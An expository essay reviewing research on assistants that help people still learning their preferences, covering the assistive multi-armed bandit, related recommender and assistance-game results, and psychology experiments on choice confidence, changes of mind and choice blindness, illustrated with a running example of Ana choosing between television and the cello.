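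### The assistive bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and chooses one each round. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one.

In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

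1. The person suggests an option, based on what they have tried so far and how rewarding it was.
2. The helper sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the option that the helper picked. The helper never sees the reward.

Ana asks for television or the cello each evening, the assistant sets up one of them, and only she knows how the evening went. This assistant has more power than most because it can overrule her every night.

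Suppose that cello evenings go well 70% of the time and television evenings 50% of the time, and that a good evening counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Each television evening is then worth 0.2 less on average than a cello evening. Ana's regret is the sum of these losses, so 40 television evenings out of 100 give a regret of 8. Ana and her assistant are *consistent* if their average regret per evening approaches zero as the number of evenings grows. This standard is weak, because they could choose badly for three years and still meet it, as long as they eventually stopped.

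The rates never change, so this Ana is discovering a preference she already has. She doesn't enjoy the cello more as she gets better at it, and the assistant can't change her tastes.

### Helping someone who already knows

If Ana already knows that she prefers the cello and asks for television only through random slips, the assistant can simply choose whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two of them continue. With two options, the limit is:

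*difference in value ÷ (√p − √q)²*

Here *p* is the share of her requests for the better option and *q* the share for the worse one. If she asks for the cello 80% of the time, the limit is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, so she will never lose more than the equivalent of one good evening to her slips. If she asks for it only 60% of the time, the limit is about 10.

No strategy can do this well in an ordinary bandit. For any strategy, regret keeps growing at some payout rates, and the best strategies only limit it to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Helping a learner is harder still, because the helper knows no more than the learner does and usually less. The easy result also depends on Ana requesting the better option most often, which she won't do if she lapses on most evenings.

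### How copying gets stuck

Helping a learner by copying their most frequent request can fail badly. Chan and colleagues show this with a case where the person knows the value of one option but not the other.

Suppose Ana knows that television evenings go well half the time but doesn't know how often cello evenings do. She is a greedy learner, meaning she asks for whichever option has the better average so far. She tries the cello first, and she stays with it if the averages are equal. Her first cello evening has a 30% chance of going badly. If it does, her cello average is 0, so she asks for television on the second evening.

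The assistant has now heard one request for the cello and one for television. If it settles ties by following her latest request, it puts on the television. A television evening teaches her nothing about the cello, so she asks for television again on the third evening, which gives television the majority. From then on, she always asks for television and the assistant always puts it on. This happens at least 30% of the time and adds 0.2 to their regret each evening, so their long-run average regret is at least 0.06 per evening, and they are not consistent.

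A greedy learner can also get stuck without an assistant. On her own, Ana gives up the cello for good as soon as her bad cello evenings outnumber her good ones, which happens with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%. In this example, the copying assistant lowers that probability to about 33%, because once she has asked for the cello several times, it keeps her playing through a short run of bad luck. The theorem therefore shows only that an assistant can fail to rescue someone from a mistake, not that it causes the mistake.

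The example also shows why noisy optimality is a poor model of a learner. It treats Ana's mistakes as random slips, so a mistake tonight has no effect on tomorrow. But if one unlucky evening makes her dislike the cello, she avoids it and misses the evenings that would have corrected her opinion.

A helper that explores can solve Ana's problem. In another of the paper's proofs, the helper reserves some rounds for each option, regardless of what the person asks for, and follows the person's most frequent request in all the other rounds. The reserved rounds never stop, but they become rarer. Ana's assistant might reserve evenings 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, alternating between the cello and television. That takes up 10 of the first 100 evenings but only 100 of the first 10,000.

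Suppose her first cello evening goes badly and her next one, on evening 9, goes well. Her average for the cello is back to a half, so she asks for it from evening 10. Her earlier requests for television still outnumber her requests for the cello at first, but by evening 17 the assistant is giving her the cello again. If evening 9 had also gone badly, she would have needed more of the reserved evenings, which grow further apart. She would still ask for the cello eventually, because her average for it must approach 70% if she keeps trying it.

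This method works for anyone who most often asks for whatever has gone best so far, even if some of their requests are random. It means giving Ana the cello on some evenings when she has asked for television. The simulated person puts up with this, but a real assistant would have to get her agreement, perhaps by proposing in advance that she try the cello again every few weeks.

### Requests that report how it went

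A person who learns badly on their own may be very easy to help. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy in which a player repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one.

If Ana followed this rule without help, she would switch to television after 30% of her cello evenings and back to the cello after 50% of her television evenings. In the long run she would spend five evenings in eight on the cello and the other three on television. Her average regret would stay at 0.075 per evening forever, because the rule depends only on what happened last night.

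But an assistant that knows she follows the rule can work out how every evening went. If she played the cello last night, asking for it again means it went well, and asking for television means it went badly. The assistant then has all the information she has and can apply the best known bandit strategy to it. The paper proves that the two of them can do as well as an ideal player who sees the rewards directly, at least when every result is either good or bad.

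To do this, the assistant has to treat her requests as evidence of how her evenings went rather than as instructions. If it reckons that 14 of her 20 cello evenings have gone well, it might give her the cello even after she has asked for television. She has to accept this and keep following the rule. If she sometimes asks for television because she wants a change, the assistant will wrongly record a bad evening.

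She could equally well use a code that makes no sense as a way of choosing, such as asking for the cello after every good evening and television after every bad one, whatever she did. What matters is how much her requests tell the assistant. The researchers express this as a minimum number of bits of information about which option is best:

*(1 − f) × log₂N − 1*

*N* is the number of options and *f* is the highest acceptable chance that the helper picks a worse one. If *f* is 10%, the person's requests must carry at least 0.8 bits of information for four options and 2.6 bits for sixteen. With only two options, the formula gives a negative number, so it places no limit on Ana's assistant. The same minimum applies to what her requests reveal about her experiences. If she has hardly tried an option, or her requests barely depend on how it went, no helper can compensate.

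This suggests that an assistant could help someone who doesn't know what she wants by asking her how things went. Ana may be unable to say whether she prefers the cello, but she can probably say whether last night went well. Asking her would be much simpler than decoding her requests, though the assistant would still need a model of how she answers.

Signals are also useful to a person who already knows what they want, if the helper starts with a strong prior. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small structure. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. That is the only good move for the first shape, but also one of two equally good moves for the second.

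A robot that doesn't treat the move as a signal therefore doubles the odds of the right shape. If it began with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, it still considers that shape more likely. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape, and the person could not have prevented this with any other move. A robot that expects signals infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have avoided confusion by placing their block on top, so it builds the right one whatever its prior. This works because the person has a definite goal to signal, which Ana doesn't yet have.

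### Four options over fifty rounds

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on bandits with four options and 50 rounds. They drew each option's chance of success at random from 0 to 1, so a player who always chose the best option would succeed about 40 times on average. The simulated people used one of five learning rules:

- *Epsilon-greedy* picks the best option so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
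- *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats successes and switches after failures.
- *Thompson sampling* picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best.
- *Upper credible limit* favours options that might plausibly turn out to be very good, with some random noise. Researchers have used it to model how people behave in bandit tasks.
- The *Gittins index* is the optimal rule for a player who plays forever and values later rewards less.

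A sixth simulated person already knew the best option and made random slips.

The researchers trained a separate helper for each kind of person. Each helper was a neural network that took as input the person's latest suggestion and the option the helper had picked in the previous round. The training program ran each helper with thousands of simulated people and used their rewards to adjust the helper's responses so that those rewards increased. During the tests, the helpers received no information about rewards.

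With its own helper, win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted rule. The helper added 3.75 successes, which implies a regret of about 7.25 without help. The other learners also did better with help, except the Gittins index, which had little room for improvement and did slightly worse. The researchers attribute this loss to imperfect training.

They also measured how much a person's first five suggestions revealed about which option was best. Across the rules and some variants of them, regret with help was lower when the suggestions revealed more (correlation −0.82). A person was easier to help when their choices were less random.

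Besides having the helper overrule every request, the researchers tried two other ways to help. In one, the person and helper took turns choosing. In the other, the helper decided each round whether to pick an option itself or let the person choose. Three of the learners still benefited in both versions. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful as a code because the person now got whatever option they chose.

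The helper that moved first learned to try all the options so that the person could experience them, then let the person choose for a while and watched, and finally settled on what seemed to be their favourite. A helper trained to assume that the person already knew their favourite skipped the trials. An assistant could follow the same pattern with Ana by arranging a fair trial of both activities before it infers much from her choices. It should be more reluctant to copy the last stage, because the simulated helper loses little by taking over when tastes never change and the simulation ends after 50 rounds, whereas Ana would have years of evenings left in which her tastes could change.

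### Helpers with the wrong human model

Each helper had so far worked with the kind of person it was trained on. The researchers then paired every helper with every kind of person. The table shows the average change in successes over 50 rounds compared with no help, for some of these pairings.

| Simulated person | Helper trained for that person | Helper trained for epsilon-greedy | Helper trained for Gittins index | Helper trained for someone who knows but slips |
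|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows but slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The last column shows the effect of assuming noisy optimality. An epsilon-greedy learner gained 2.13 successes from a helper that understood how they learned, but lost 3.95, about a tenth of a perfect player's score, with a helper that assumed they already knew what they wanted. The learner's early suggestions probably caused the loss, because this helper treats them as good evidence of what the person wants when they may reflect only one lucky try. Four of the five learners would have done better with no help than with this helper.

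The exception is the upper credible limit rule, which gained 1.28 under the same wrong assumption. This exception is important because researchers have used that rule to model real people. A helper that steadies a noisy person's choices may do some good even if its model of why they vary is wrong. The correct model still gained nearly twice as much, and one simulated rule is not strong evidence about people. But the full table gives weaker support than the epsilon-greedy row alone for the claim that ignoring learning always does harm.

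Knowing that the person is learning isn't enough either. Every helper except the one trained for the epsilon-greedy learner made that learner worse off, including those trained for other learners. The helper trained for the Gittins index harmed everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner, perhaps because it expected the person to explore sensibly without help. The helper trained for epsilon-greedy was the safest choice, since it helped every learner except the Gittins index learner, as well as the person who knew what they wanted but sometimes chose wrongly. A designer who didn't know how Ana learns might reasonably start with that one.

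A person's choices can also mislead an observer that has the wrong model of the person. The researchers showed an observer five of a person's choices and measured how much probability it then assigned to the true success rates. For three of the five learners, an observer that assumed noisy optimality assigned the true rates less probability than it had before seeing any choices. An observer with the right model of learning assigned them more in every case, though only slightly more for Thompson sampling and upper credible limit.

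### What a learner's choices can reveal

These helpers had only 50 rounds. Other researchers have asked how much a helper could learn from a learner's choices given unlimited time.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender system whose user is still learning what they enjoy. The user has a range of plausible values for each kind of item, and the range narrows with experience. They reject a recommendation only when they are confident that another kind of item is better, meaning that the top of the recommended item's range is no higher than the bottom of the other's. The system records whether they accept, but not how much they enjoyed the item.

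The system learns more from rejections than from acceptances, because the user accepts anything that might still be good. But early rejections are unreliable. The user's ranges can be too narrow at first, and after a run of bad luck the user may confidently reject what would have been their favourite. Yao and colleagues therefore have the system collect many acceptances before it treats any rejection as final. With two kinds of item and a standard formula for the ranges, it needs 40 acceptances to find the favourite with 90% confidence, and 400 for 99%.

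When the system observes only whether the user accepts or rejects each item, cutting the chance of error from 10% to 1% multiplies the time needed by ten. If it could observe how much the user enjoyed each item, the time would roughly double. The researchers prove that no method can avoid the tenfold increase using only accept or reject. A more adventurous user, who keeps wider ranges, makes the early stage much shorter, but the system then takes longer to separate the options at the end. For Ana's assistant, 400 evenings is more than a year, which is another reason to ask her how things went.

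*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* as the closest earlier work, but studies what an observer can infer about the learner's rewards, not how to help the learner. It assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by guessing each time that it is the one the learner chose last. The total loss from these guesses is at most slightly more than the learner's regret.

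The observer can't work out how much the learner likes the other options. Someone who soon settles on the cello shows that it is their favourite, but not whether television is a close second. The paper proves that any method of estimating the strength of these preferences would stay wrong indefinitely for some learner. Ana's assistant could therefore learn what to plan for Tuesday but not whether she likes playing enough to justify the price of lessons.

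The observer can infer how strong Ana's preferences are under a different assumption. Suppose that, however much she learns, she still sometimes chooses the worse option, and does so more often when the two options are closer in value. If the observer knows how random her choices are, it can use how often she picks each option to estimate how far apart they are in value. As with the mathematical results on fixed preferences, some of what the observer seems to learn about Ana comes from its model of how humans choose.

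### People in place of simulated learners

Some of the same researchers had already paired real people with artificial helpers. For *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues recruited 52 people online to play six slot machines, with 30 pulls per game. In each round, players named a machine, saw the helper's suggestion, and then made the final choice themselves.

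How well a helper played alone poorly predicted how well people did with its advice. Two helpers used almost the same method, which favours machines that might still prove good, but one of them explored less as the game went on. Playing alone, that one had a regret of 22, while the other helper and unassisted people each had 23. When the two helpers advised people, the gap between them grew from one point to six, and people with the better adviser did better than either they or it did alone. People advised by a much weaker helper, which had a regret of 36 alone, did about as well as those advised by the helper with a regret of 23.

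People switched to the helper's suggestion immediately only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions seemed to affect their later choices. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose the machines that the best helper would have recommended. When they could see its recommendations, they took fewer than two. A designer who counted only immediate switches would have missed most of the helper's influence. Ana might likewise ignore every suggestion to practise on a Tuesday and still be playing more by the end of the month.

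People also tended to do best with a helper that explored as they did. Of those who tried everything early and then settled, 57% got their best score with the helper that did the same. Of those who kept switching throughout, 39% did best with a simple greedy helper and only 16% with the one that was best overall. Pandya and colleagues sorted people into these groups by hand after looking at their choices, so the pattern needs to be tested again on new data. The players were also learning which machines paid, and presumably already knew that they wanted more money, so their task may be quite different from finding out whether one likes the cello.

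Chan and colleagues did not test the assistive bandit on people. Looking back in 2026, Lawrence Chan still thought that people often learn their preferences only through experience, and that helpers need to allow for this. He considered the result about copying a greedy learner the most important, and thought it fairly obvious that an informative person is easier to help. His main criticism was that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and he thought the paper would be much stronger if a simple application to real human data replaced most of the theorems and some of the experiments. The project began with a more general model, and he felt that reducing it to bandits removed much of what was interesting.

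Chan also pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to build a practical helper that allows for learning, because the team left that problem to the neural network's training. AI developers have mostly trained models on people's ratings of answers instead, and the usual methods don't explicitly account for raters who are unsure what they want.

### Guarantees when preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient learning methods with proven limits on regret for repeated games between a person and an assistant. The person always knows their current preference, which changes only in a preset sequence. Unlike the helper in the assistive bandit, the assistant sees the reward.

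The person and the assistant have to develop a shared code because the assistant can base its choices only on the person's actions. If there are more possible preferences than actions, some preferences have to share a signal, and finding the best way to group them would take too long in large games. The paper therefore measures regret against about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/*e*) of what the best possible code would earn. It proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a higher share.

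The regret grows roughly as *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, or as the square root of *T* if the two agree on part of the code in advance. Ignoring constants that depend on the number of actions, total regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 1,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. We can conclude very little from such guarantees about a single winter of evenings.

They also fail if the preferences can react to what happens in the game. The paper proves this with an opponent who watches the play and picks each new preference to cause the most trouble. With three preferences and two signals, a fixed code chosen with hindsight would be right at least two-thirds of the time, but the opponent can limit the players to being right half the time. The players therefore score at least a sixth of a point less per round than that code, however long they play.

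This doesn't prove that nobody can help a person whose preferences respond to the help, because Ana's tastes are not chosen to make her assistant fail. If practising makes her keener on the cello, a helper could learn this and plan around it. Researchers would need a realistic account of how tastes respond to help before they could prove anything useful about such cases. They would also have to decide whether to measure regret by the tastes she started with or by those the assistant helped create.

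## Experiments on metacognition: confidence as a sign of an unsettled preference

The simulated people in those models made requests but never said how sure they were. Psychologists have spent more than a decade testing how much people's confidence reveals about their preferences, mostly by asking them to choose between snacks.

### Measuring confidence when no answer is right

When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, a researcher can check whether they feel more confident when they are right. A choice between crisps and chocolate has no right answer, so researchers separately measure how much each item is worth to the person and compare the choices and confidence ratings with those values.

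In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 31 hungry participants bid for snacks in an auction designed to encourage them to bid what each snack was worth to them. A computer drew a random price and sold the participant the snack at that price if their bid was at least as high. If crisps were worth £2 to someone, bidding £3 would risk having to pay £2.50, while bidding £1 would risk missing the chance to buy them at £1.50. The participants then chose between pairs of snacks and reported after each choice how confident they were that they had chosen well. The researchers divided the choices into a more confident half and a less confident half, and measured how closely the choices in each half followed the bids. Other experiments use a simple liking scale instead of an auction.

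Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their better choices from their worse ones. For preferences, a "better" choice is one that agrees with the values the person gave earlier. Suppose two people each price some snacks and then make 100 choices between pairs of them. Each person picks the snack they priced higher 80 times and feels sure about 50 of the choices. The first person's choices agree with her prices 48 times out of 50 when she feels sure and 32 times out of 50 when she doesn't. The second person's agree 40 times out of 50 either way. A helper can use the first person's doubts to tell which choices are less likely to match her prices, but the second person's doubts don't provide this information.

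This measure is imperfect because the prices are also reports and may be wrong. Someone who chooses the snack they priced lower may have made a mistake, or may have thought of something new since pricing the snacks.

Benedetto De Martino and colleagues applied the approach in a 2013 brain-imaging study and found that people were more confident when the two options were further apart in value. But people can also be unsure what an option is worth. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019) therefore distinguishes decision confidence, how sure someone is that they chose the better option, from belief confidence, how sure they are of an option's value. Comay (2026) notes that researchers have usually treated decision confidence as a reflective judgement of one's own accuracy, and have studied belief confidence mainly in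 work on learning from rewards.

Ana has watched television on hundreds of evenings and knows it is worth about 6 out of 10 to her. An evening with the cello might be worth anything from 2 to 9. Her confidence in her estimate is high for television and low for the cello, and she may feel only moderately sure when she chooses between them.

Boldt and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in 21 people who were learning how much two slot machines paid. On most trials, participants saw a payout from one machine, estimated its average and rated their confidence in the estimate. On the rest, they chose a machine and rated their confidence in the choice. Being sure of the chosen machine's value raised their confidence in the choice about as much as estimating that value to be high did. Being sure of the rejected machine's value also raised their confidence in the choice. So if Ana feels unsure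 about tonight's choice, it may be because she knows too little about one of the options, even if she knows the other well.

### Doubt and changes of mind

In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) showed participants the same choice again later and found that they were more likely to change their minds if they had felt unsure the first time. This effect was strongest in participants whose confidence ratings were most accurate. Participants were also more consistent when they were confident, with fewer violations of transitivity, such as preferring crisps to nuts and nuts to raisins, but raisins to crisps.

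Part of this is unsurprising, because when two options are nearly equal, people find it hard to be sure and a small change of mood can reverse their choice. But an assistant that sees only Ana's evenings has no other measure of how close her options are, so her confidence would be useful even if it showed only that.

The result also supports the factual part of Raz's remark about reflective equilibrium, that people are likely to give up judgements in which they have little confidence. However, Folke and colleagues' participants only faced the same choice twice. They did not have to consider new arguments or compare their choices with a principle.

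Bulley (2022), in *Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control*, found a similar pattern when people chose between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. People were more confident in choices that matched their separate valuations of the rewards. They changed their minds more often about choices they were unsure of, and a manipulation that made people more patient affected those choices more. Bulley concludes that such decisions are ordinary comparisons of value, not a special contest of self-control. If that is right, some of Ana's apparent lapses may be close choices between two things she likes.

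It also means that an assistant probably has the most influence over Ana when she is least sure. A suggestion that would have no effect on a contented viewer might determine what an undecided one watches. When Ana's confidence is low, the assistant therefore has reason to be careful with its suggestions as well as to offer her more to try.

In a task with right answers, researchers can also see whether a change of mind was an improvement. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, four people judged the direction of moving dots and could change their answer while moving a hand to give it. For three of the four, these changes corrected errors more often than they introduced them. Preferences can't be scored this way. If Ana switches from television to the cello and back within a week, the assistant can tell that her preference is unstable, but not whether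 either switch was a mistake.

### Trying the other option

In a second experiment, Boldt and colleagues asked whether doubt makes people explore. Thirty participants chose between two machines on 75% of trials and rated the machines on the rest. They saw only the chosen machine's payout, so they had to play a machine to learn about it. The researchers counted a choice as exploration when someone picked the machine they had most recently rated lower.

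Participants explored on 22% of choices, compared with 13% in the first experiment, where they could learn about both machines by watching. They explored more when they were unsure what their favourite was worth, and less when they thought the two machines were far apart in value. Some of these choices may not have been exploration, because a person could have changed their mind since the last rating and picked their new favourite.

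Doubt about the favourite machine predicted exploration, but doubt about the lower-rated machine did not reliably predict it on its own. Ana's doubts are mostly about the cello, and she already knows what television is like, so she might explore less than a beginner should. The assistant would then have to suggest some cello evenings instead of waiting for her to ask.

Doubt can also arise because an option's value varies. In the same experiment, people were less confident about machines whose payouts had varied more. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* reports two preregistered experiments that controlled this variation directly and found that it affected confidence, and a third, with ordinary foods, that suggested the same. After ten years of practice, Ana might know exactly what playing the cello is like, and her preference might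 be as settled as it will ever be. She could still be unsure whether to play on a given evening, because half her evenings with the cello are wonderful and half are dreadful.

One way to tell these cases apart is to see whether Ana's confidence rises with experience. In Boldt and colleagues' first experiment, average belief confidence rose from 0.36 to 0.58 between the early and late parts of a block of trials, while the average error in people's estimates fell from 11 points to 8. But for 20 of the 21 participants, confidence tended to fall after a payout far from what they expected. If Ana feels less sure the morning after an unexpectedly good practice, she may have just learned something, and the assistant shouldn't treat the drop as a sign that the trial is failing.

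### Deciding how long to think

Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, propose that people also use confidence to decide how hard to think. In their model, a person starts with a quick, rough impression of what each option is worth. Thinking makes the impressions more precise and may move them in either direction, but it takes effort. The person chooses the amount of effort, *z*, that makes the following as large as possible:

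*R × P(z) − α × z*

*P(z)* is the confidence the person expects to have after spending *z* units of effort. Confidence here means the probability that the chosen option is the better one for them. *R* is how much it matters to be confident, and *α* is the penalty for each unit of effort. In effect, people keep thinking until the extra confidence is no longer worth the effort.

The person doesn't know which option further thought will favour, but they can expect it to make them more confident. This is because new considerations tend to make two nearly equal options less equal in the person's view, and the person then chooses the one they prefer.

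Suppose Ana's first impression gives television 6 out of 10 and the cello 5, each with a standard deviation of 2. She is then 64% confident that television is better. Suppose also that each minute of thought adds as much precision as her first impression had, and moves each value up or down at random with a variance of 2. If *R* is 100 and each minute costs 5, the model gives these results:

| Minutes of thought | Expected confidence | After subtracting the cost of effort |
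|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64 |
| 1 | 77% | 72 |
| 2 | 84% | 74 |
| 3 | 88% | 73 |
| 4 | 91% | 71 |

She does best to stop thinking after two minutes. By then, there is a 36% chance that she has changed her mind and prefers the cello. On average, the option she chooses will have gained about two points relative to the other. If the decision mattered 50% more, with *R* at 150, she would think for three minutes. If her first impression had been 8 for television and 4 for the cello, she would have been 92% confident and chosen immediately, because the first minute of thought would have added less than a percentage point to her confidence.

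The model therefore predicts that people will be slower, try harder, feel less confident and change their minds more often when the options are close in value or when they are unsure what the options are worth. Their valuations should also change most in these cases. Lee and Daunizeau tested this with 41 people in Paris, who rated how much they liked 148 foods and how certain they were of each rating. The participants then chose one food from each of 74 pairs and rated all the foods again. The table shows how strongly each measure was related to the first ratings, where 0 means no relationship.

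| Measure | Larger difference in liking | More certainty about liking |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Reported effort | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Confidence in the choice | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Changes of mind | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Change in valuations | −0.09 | −0.04 |

All ten relationships were in the predicted direction, but none was strong. People also took longer when they knew they would have to eat the food they chose, and chose faster when every second cost them €0.20, as expected if people trade effort against confidence. But they didn't report making less effort when time cost money. The model captured 81% of the variation that simple regressions on the same ratings could capture, so its advantage is in explaining many measures with one mechanism rather than in predicting any one of them especially well.

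Lee and Daunizeau counted a change of mind when someone chose the food they had first rated lower and then rated it higher afterwards. This happened in 14.5% of choices. In about another 12%, people made the same kind of choice but still rated the chosen food lower afterwards. So the later ratings didn't support nearly half of the choices that seemed to show a new preference. An assistant that rearranged Ana's week after every surprising evening would often be responding to a mistake rather than a change in what she wants.

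In De Martino's brain scans, the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, was more active when people were less confident. De Martino and colleagues thought it was involved in turning a comparison of values into a confidence report. Lee and Daunizeau use the model to suggest that the region may instead provide the mental resources that people use on hard choices.

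### What an assistant could see

Ana's assistant may not be able to ask her to rate her confidence every evening, and she would probably find that annoying. But confidence also affects behaviour, for example how long a person takes to choose, how often they look back and forth between the options, and whether they later reverse the choice.

People tend to be less sure of slow choices. *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* (2025) found a clear negative correlation between confidence and decision time in three of four experiments, averaging between −0.26 and −0.32. A correlation of −0.3 means decision time accounts for about 9% of the variation in confidence. In the snack auction study, people were also less confident when they looked back and forth more. People in an experiment led by Arkady Zgonnikov sometimes changed their minds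 without new information, usually after a long first deliberation, according to Neuroscience News' *Being uncertain about a choice makes a change-of-mind more likely*. A laboratory in Dresden replicated the result.

Slowness has other causes, however. Lee and Daunizeau's participants took longer to choose between two foods they disliked than between two they liked. Similarly, Ana may take an hour to choose between doing her tax return and cleaning the oven, even though her opinion of both is settled. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found that people were more confident when the option they chose had a higher value, even after controlling for the difficulty of the choice.

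Eye movements are also hard to interpret. Folke and colleagues found that gaze reflected uncertainty but did not directly affect changes of mind. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* examines where people look after they have decided but before they respond, so a long look at the chosen item may be a result of the decision. Rueegg, in *Why We Feel Confident About Decisions We Make*, reports neuroscientist Rafael Polanía's suggestion that smart glasses could track how attentive people are and alert them when they should question a decision. This might help someone who was about to sign a contract without reading it. If Ana kept glancing between the cello and the sofa, it would be harder to tell whether she was in doubt or just looking for something.

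Even a person with settled tastes may choose differently in a different state, so reversals don't prove that a preference is unsettled, though they seem the most direct evidence. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* argues that people value things according to a changing "mindset", which includes their needs, goals and focus of attention. Seeing chips, for example, may remind someone that they want something salty, which may also affect their next few choices. The study found that the values people placed on snacks shifted within a single session. If Ana chooses television when tired and the cello when rested, her reversals may be entirely predictable from how tired she is.

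Suppose Ana starts one activity and switches to the other on four evenings out of ten. If a contented viewer would do this on 10% of evenings and someone still finding out what she likes would do it on 30%, the record multiplies the odds that Ana is still finding out by about 18. Suppose she also hesitated on seven of the ten evenings, and that a contented viewer would hesitate on 30% of evenings and someone still finding out on 50%. The hesitation alone would multiply the odds by 13. But the assistant can't multiply 18 by 13, because the same doubt may have caused both the hesitation and the switching, in which case it would be counting that doubt twice.

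Someone who wants to play the cello but lapses would also switch, so the assistant should note the direction. That person will mostly take out the cello and then end up watching television, while someone who is still finding out what they want should switch both ways, sometimes abandoning a dull episode to practise. This seems a reasonable guess about Ana, but the percentages are invented, and we can't get the real ones from choices between snacks.

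The assistant can make a sensible plan with only a rough estimate of how likely Ana is to stop. Say a year of lessons costs £600 in advance, or £60 a month if she can stop whenever she likes. Paying monthly costs £720 if she continues for the year and £120 if she stops after two months, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of her stopping after two months is above 20%. If she has been choosing slowly and often reversing her choices, the chance could easily be higher than that, so the assistant should pay monthly.

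Software has a further problem, because its presence may affect the signs it measures. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) studied changes of mind in a perceptual task with a partner. According to PsyPost's article on the research, *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, people felt less confident and switched answers more often when they thought their partner was a machine, although they performed just as well. They changed their answers in about half of the trials where they felt unsure, but in only 16% of those where their first answer was wrong. If something similar happens with preferences, a program might make Ana hesitant and then count her hesitation as a sign that her tastes were unsettled.

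### Does choosing change the preference?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about the change in valuations that Lee and Daunizeau measured. The psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two of them and rate them again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uneasy about having given up something good, so they persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

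M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the ratings could move apart even if choosing had no effect. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 for biscuits and 5 for crisps, but her ratings vary from day to day and she happens to give both 5.5. She will probably choose the biscuits, because she likes them more, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 5. The gap between her ratings would then widen, even though her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings did not show.

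Researchers can test for this artefact by having some people make their choices only after rating everything twice, so that choosing can't have caused any change between the ratings. Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that the artefact probably contributes to their results. But they report that close options moved apart more when the choices came between the two ratings than when they came after both, so the artefact is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

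They also disagree with the dissonance account about when the change happens. In their model, people revise their valuations while deciding and choose accordingly. In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and colleagues (2019) used brain imaging and eye tracking to look for these changes while people made hard choices between items they had valued equally. Popular Science's *When faced with tough choices, your brain secretly tips the scales* gives the example of someone who chose popcorn over Pringles and later valued the popcorn at $3.10 and the Pringles at $2.50. On average, participants looked 60 milliseconds longer at the item they went on to choose. Katharina Voigt told the magazine that the experiment couldn't show whether preferences continue to change afterwards.

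It matters to a helper whether Ana's valuations change before or after she chooses. If they change while she is thinking, she may be remembering how good it felt to get a phrase right, which is a reason to prefer the cello. If they change after she has chosen, she may only be making herself comfortable with the decision. Either way, an assistant that makes her choose between two nearly equal evenings every night may strengthen whichever preference happens to win first. If she and the assistant agreed in advance on a trial of both, she would face fewer of those choices.

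### People's accounts of their own choices

Confidence is useful only if people have some access to their own preferences, and a series of experiments suggests that this access is poor. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. People usually failed to notice, and many explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness.

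Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they do things and offer plausible theories instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but didn't mention its position when explaining their choice. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a thesis on choice blindness, Vogel (2024) reviews research suggesting that people interpret themselves with much the same mechanisms they use to interpret others.

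These findings give us more reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices than to distrust their confidence. Someone can be wrong about why they like a face and still be right that the choice was close. Folke and colleagues show only that people are more likely to reverse choices they doubted, so the results don't depend on people knowing their reasons. If Ana judges how sure she is partly by noticing how long she took, an assistant that has timed her may be at less of a disadvantage than it seems.

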